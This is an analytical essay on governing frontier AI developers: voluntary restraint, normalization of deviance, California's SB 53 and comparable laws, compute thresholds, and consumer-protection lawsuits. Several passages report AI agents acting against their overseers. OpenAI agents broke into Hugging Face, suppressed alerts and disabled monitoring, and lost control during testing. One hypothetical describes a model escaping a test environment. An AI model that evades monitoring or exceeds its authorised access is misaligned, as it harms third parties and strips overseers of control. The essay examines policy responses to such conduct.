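In Amodei's account, restraint spreads through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

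This is a plausible way for a norm to spread, and it fits the leverage that scarce researchers have over employers, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic pulls other companies along in the race on capabilities as well as the one on safety. It tries to lead the industry so that it has the most influence on safety, and its lead pushes rivals to build more powerful models.

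The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's promised restraint is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the delay would total 84 days.

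Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, American companies might gain most of that time by slowing down together, but a decade of slower progress would require a treaty.

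Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision with the industry at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading developer can gain from an agreement that slows its competitors, so smaller developers have a reason to suspect the terms even if Amodei is sincere. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

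### When a norm drifts towards risk

Norms can also make an industry more reckless. If people judge what is acceptable by what their colleagues do, a small lapse that causes no harm may become the new standard, and the next lapse may then move further from the original one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts.

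Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. But the shuttles kept coming back, and managers began to treat the damage as normal. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA had once expected proof that a launch was safe, but by then it expected the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe.

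Space shuttles had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before the *Challenger* disaster, but that record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 62 per cent. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate of about 1.5 per cent.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They identify four causes:

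- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Each success without a disaster lowers the standard for the next decision.
- Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers come to trust the companies they are supposed to check.

Their other two cases are Three Mile Island, where operators had become used to handling small faults informally, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI, because developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether their systems pass.

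The argument is especially worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A developer could follow its safety procedure exactly before every release while slowly becoming less strict about what counts as a warning. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic two months before they understood it. They may have become less strict in this way, or they may have lacked the information to interpret what they saw.

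Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that three disasters cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. INPO also shows that an industry can become more careful after a bad accident. The operators at Three Mile Island had become casual about small faults, and within a few years inspectors from rival companies were looking for that habit.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers treat earlier successful releases as precedent rather than proof and produce new evidence of safety for each more capable model. In all three disasters, people inside the organisation raised concerns through the proper channels, but their superiors overruled them. Barkett and colleagues therefore propose that managers answer every safety objection in writing, and that objections also go to someone outside the chain of managers who want the release.

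## What rules on developers add, and whether pressure helps or displaces them

A developer can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but a law binds the company until legislators or judges change it. Laws can also bind rivals that never promised anything, and make a company reveal what it would rather hide. The laws on frontier AI use only part of this power, mostly requiring developers to write safety plans, follow them and report on them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law.

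### The laws in December 2026

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier developers. All three laws concern transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
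|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report on each new model, summarise risks from internal use | Similar to California's | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, protect the model from theft |
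| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a large developer must write its own plan explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. No official has to approve the plan. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, but the plan can be changed as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

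In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, because acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave the public exposed.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also apply the strictest duties to a model below the computing threshold if the model is capable enough or has enough users.

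A $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A penalty of 3 per cent of yearly revenue would be $1.2 billion if that revenue were $40 billion.

In the earlier invented example, a developer could gain $500 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and its own expected loss from the extra accident risk was $100 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter the developer even if discovery were certain, but a $1.2 billion penalty would if the chance of discovery were above one third.

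Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53's penalties.

Congress has passed no comparable law. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The federal government's pre-release testing scheme remains voluntary. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

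### Five tests

The table gives rough judgements of how well outside pressure and rules do on five tests.

| Test | Outside pressure | Rules on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches training and internal use | Weakly, except through employees | Yes, if the law says so |
| Binds every competitor | No | Yes, above the threshold and within the territory |
| Obtains hidden information | Only what companies volunteer or insiders leak | Yes, through required reports and subpoenas |
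| Acts quickly | Often within days or months | Usually takes years |
| Reaches foreign and open-weight developers | Foreign ones, if they want the customer | Partly, and only before the weights are public |

SB 53 covers training, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model. The European law is weaker here, because its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. It may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research in San Francisco.

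Rules bind every competitor, whereas a company that refuses to join a voluntary scheme usually has no duties at all. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way if it wants to offer its models in Europe.

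Even a law can treat competitors unequally. Under SB 53, a developer with yearly revenue below $500 million must still report serious incidents, but only larger developers face civil penalties.

Rules have the clearest advantage when information is hidden. In autumn 2026, Anthropic voluntarily let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

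California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand documents from OpenAI and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. He now alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, a customer who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have known of at most a third of the incidents.

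However, SB 53 gives buyers much less information than it gives the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymous totals. A hospital choosing between two developers could learn that the industry had six serious incidents, but not that one company had all of them.

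The law does help buyers in another way, by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Insurers and large customers could use these summaries to write better contracts.

Pressure is much faster than rulemaking. OpenAI reopened its Pentagon contract three days after announcing it. California's legislators proposed their first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but developers had no duties under its successor until January 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models more than five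 years after its proposal.

But once a law exists, it applies to every new model without another campaign, unless the legislature repeals it. Without a law, campaigners may need months to persuade nine companies to publish a safety report, and then have to check that each company keeps doing it.

Foreign developers are hard to influence through either rules or purchasing. California can act against a company that does business there, and the European Union can fine an American or Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, but neither can easily inspect a laboratory in Beijing. A multinational bank can put the same security condition into its contracts in every country, but only developers that want its business will accept it.

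Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to control through consumer pressure or rules. A developer that gives its model away loses little revenue when people refuse to use it. A law can require tests before release, but regulators cannot recall millions of downloaded copies afterwards.

### A chatbot that harms its users

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. The parents find the conversation, tell a newspaper and sue the company. Other parents delete the app, and schools block it. The developer can then change how the chatbot responds, and journalists can check the new version by talking to it.

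Outside pressure works relatively well here because users and their families can see the harm and the developer can fix it without giving up its next model. But families may discover the problem only after somebody is hurt. Some developers also care little about their reputation with parents.

Laws on frontier AI add little. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a single incident, so injuries to 1,000 people in separate chatbot conversations would not qualify.

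Other laws fill much of the gap. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher.

States are also using general consumer law. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The ten-count complaint seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company assured users ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings that it encouraged self-harm and violence.

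Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states had brought cases of this kind by November. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The allegations remain unproven, but the lawsuits could make careless companies pay for harm that their customers tolerate or never hear about.

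### A model that escapes before release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its own researchers use it in April, and plans to start selling it in July. In May, the model gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's computers.

Customers cannot refuse a model before the developer offers it to them, and they can punish the developer later only if they hear about the escape. Employees could object in April, when objecting can still make a difference, but only if they know about the danger and their managers listen.

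SB 53 imposes duties at the right time. Before April, the developer must have a plan for the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. It must then send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. But the summaries are normally due every three months, and the developer can propose a different schedule, so officials might not read about the danger until after the escape. SB 53 also gives them no power to stop the model's use.

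The duty to report an incident is also narrow. According to the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a developer has to report an incident only if it falls into one of four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

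A thief could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering the duty to report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt.

The Hugging Face attack resembled the invented case. About 700 OpenAI agents took part over two and a half days, according to the California complaint. They reached five customer datasets, but nobody died or suffered a known injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

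A stronger rule would require developers to report any escape within days, whether or not it hurt anyone. In many countries, pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes, so investigators can find a fault before it kills people. A rule could also require outside tests before wide internal use and let a regulator suspend that use after an escape.

Such a rule would not guarantee safety. The regulator would need staff who could understand the tests, and a developer might take months to recognise an escape, as OpenAI did. But a legal duty would at least give developers a reason to detect escapes quickly, even when no customer was watching.

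### How lobbying narrowed the law

A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Opponents included AI companies and, unusually for a state bill, eight of California's members of Congress, as Pho reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said after the Hugging Face attack that the veto had been a mistake.

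SB 53 passed a year later without the shutdown requirement or mandatory audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the law's weaker safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

Late amendments also reduced protection for whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

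Federal policy can weaken SB 53 further. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to disclose something that California required it to disclose, the developer would not have to disclose it. Government buyers can therefore weaken safety rules as well as add them.

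Lobbying is a serious reason not to rely on legislation alone, but a weaker reason to prefer voluntary standards. A company that can persuade a legislature to remove a requirement can usually reject the same requirement from a campaign group with less effort. Public pressure may be most useful while legislators are deciding what to remove from a bill.

Accidents can also change companies' positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that has just had an embarrassing accident gains goodwill by supporting a law. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since the law would make its rivals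 pay for the same precautions.

### What the 10²⁶ threshold misses

SB 53 covers a model if its first training run and the developer's later improvements together use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model.

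Counting later training does not put most of the 2026 Claude models over the threshold, because Kaplan's figure for them, under 10²⁶ operations, already includes that training. Some used considerably fewer operations.

Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because a company needs only one model that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have passed that threshold. But most of the law's duties apply model by model. Anthropic would not have to publish a risk report for a Claude model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or report an incident involving it, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

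The whistleblower protections are broader, probably because the drafters used a different term. They apply to dangers from a "foundation model" of any size that a frontier developer makes. A safety employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a model that the company had no duty to report on.

SB 53 may also leave a gap when a developer trains a very large model, uses it to write millions of examples and trains a smaller model on them. The law does not mention the computing used to produce the examples. The European law says the total should include it, which makes the threshold harder to avoid.

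Anthropic called the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that McCandlish blamed the computing threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside the law. The law's narrow definition of an incident was at least as important, because the attack caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

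A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to one sixth every year, a threshold lowered tenfold would cover new models with that ability for about 15 months before they fell below it again.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models over time, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise such thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models.

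These forecasts are compatible with Anthropic's request for a lower threshold, because a company with efficient methods may build a dangerous model below the threshold while less efficient companies build dozens of ordinary ones above it.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest run so far. This would keep the number of models added each year fairly steady, at 14 to 16, but it could miss even more of the efficient models, because one company's giant training run would raise the threshold for everyone.

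A computing threshold works best as a first filter, because the computing needed to train a model is easy to calculate before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold to decide which models require notification and closer examination, and then testing those models to decide which precautions they need. A law could also cover any model that tests show has dangerous abilities, however much computing was used to train it.

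Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute for that test. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to help set limits on progress. But three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of a model's final abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and its share of the work of building new models.

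Legislators could keep the threshold current by letting a regulator change it. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes a version of the bill in which a new state agency would have set the threshold from 2027. SB 53 requires only a yearly review by the Department of Technology, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt them, and companies could lobby against it.

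Developers usually keep secret how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders cannot tell which models the law covers. Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary. A simple improvement would be to require large developers to report this figure to the state for each new model.

### Can voluntary measures prevent a law?

A company might make a small concession to avoid a larger legal duty. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model this as a sequence of choices. Companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to bear the cost of organising and campaigning for a law. If it does, the two sides fight over how strict the law should be.

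Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 points to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 60. The public campaigns and ends up 40 points better off. But if companies first adopt a weaker measure worth 45 points, the law would add only 55, less than the campaign would cost. The public therefore doesn't campaign and ends up 45 points better off.

The public is slightly better off in this example, and the companies avoid a strict law. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which everyone gains this way, because nobody spends money on a political fight. They also find that American companies cut their toxic emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory that a believable threat of regulation makes companies restrain themselves.

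AI fits the model badly in two respects. First, the model requires the public to know what a voluntary measure is worth, but safety inside an AI company is hard to see, so people are likely to overestimate it. If a developer's new safety programme looks worth 45 points and is really worth 10, people who stay at home end up 30 points worse off than if they had campaigned. Second, companies can withdraw a voluntary measure later, as the leading developers did when they weakened their promises to pause. Campaigners could start again, but they might need years to rebuild their organisation.

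Experiments suggest that voluntary measures reduce demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) told some of the voters, activists and government officials in their experiments that companies had adopted modest voluntary environmental programmes. This reduced support for stricter environmental regulation by government in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

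For AI, this means a weak agreement among all frontier developers could do more to prevent legislation than a strong promise by one. Campaigners want every company to sign, but if they succeed, a law could seem unnecessary.

Measures that look painless may also reduce support for more effective ones. In six experiments for *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) let some participants choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. These participants were less likely to support a carbon tax, although the tax would cut emissions much more. The effect also appeared among people involved in making policy.

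Hagmann and colleagues found that the nudge no longer lowered support for the tax when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and reduced the apparent cost of the tax. Participants still liked the nudge. An AI campaign could take the same approach. A group that persuades a developer to publish a whistleblowing policy should say that the policy doesn't test the next model, even if that makes the victory sound smaller.

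People's own actions can have a similar effect. In an experiment in Japan, Seth Werfel (2017) asked some people to record what they had done to save energy. They were then less willing to support a carbon tax increase than people who had not done so. Someone who has cancelled ChatGPT might likewise feel that they have done enough. But Margaret Willis and Juliet Schor (2012) found in American surveys that people who shopped according to their principles were more politically active. This may only show that political people do both, but it would be surprising if ethical shopping strongly tended to replace political activity.

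The experiments recorded people's opinions or choices soon after they had read about a measure or recalled their own actions. None measured whether a legislature passed a law, which may depend far more on accidents, elections and lobbying than on a modest change in support.

California's experience, by contrast, suggests that voluntary promises can help bring about rules. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The bill made the practice compulsory. The earlier promises gave legislators an existing standard to use and made it harder for companies to argue that they couldn't follow one.

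Voluntary action seems most likely to lead to a law when some companies comply and others do not. Those that comply want their rivals to bear the same costs, and legislators can see that the measure is practical but that promises are not enough. If all companies agree on a weak standard, their agreement is more likely to delay a law than lead to one. This suggests that campaigners should ask companies to support legislation publicly as well as make voluntary changes. QuitGPT's organisers moved in this direction when they shifted their focus from cancelling subscriptions to the funding of political candidates.

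### Turning a promise into a legal duty

When public pressure leads a developer to make a promise, consumer protection law can make that promise enforceable, even if the developer did not intend this and no AI law covers the conduct. For example, a developer might announce that it monitors all its AI agents, and customers might rely on the statement. If the company knows that it does not monitor some of them, a government agency may be able to sue it for deception.

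In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike of using sweatshops, and the company publicly defended how its suppliers treated workers. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's consumer laws, alleging that Nike's statements were false. In 2002 the state's highest court ruled four to three that these laws could apply to the statements. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, without a trial on whether the statements were false.

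The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

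The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

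California has gone further and sued OpenAI. Its complaint of 16 November alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive because the company knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

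OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone or broke the law.

The size of any penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI could ignore. If it counted one million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty.

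The deception claim covers misleading people about a danger, but not creating the danger, so a developer that openly described its safeguards as poor would be hard to accuse of deception. California's public nuisance claim could cover more, including a model that nobody has bought, because it is based on the allegation that OpenAI's conduct itself endangers the public.

Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that former makers of lead paint had created a public nuisance by promoting it for homes, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state had applied nuisance law too broadly. The case against OpenAI is even more unusual, because much of it concerns harm that has not yet happened.

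Suing companies over their promises can also make them promise less. While Kasky's case was under way, Nike decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report. An AI developer's lawyers might similarly advise it to replace "we test every model before internal use" with "we take testing seriously".

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan. It separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or compliance with the plan, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can still write a plan so vague that no one could prove the company broke it. Singer and colleagues list the plans' level of detail among the choices California still has to make.
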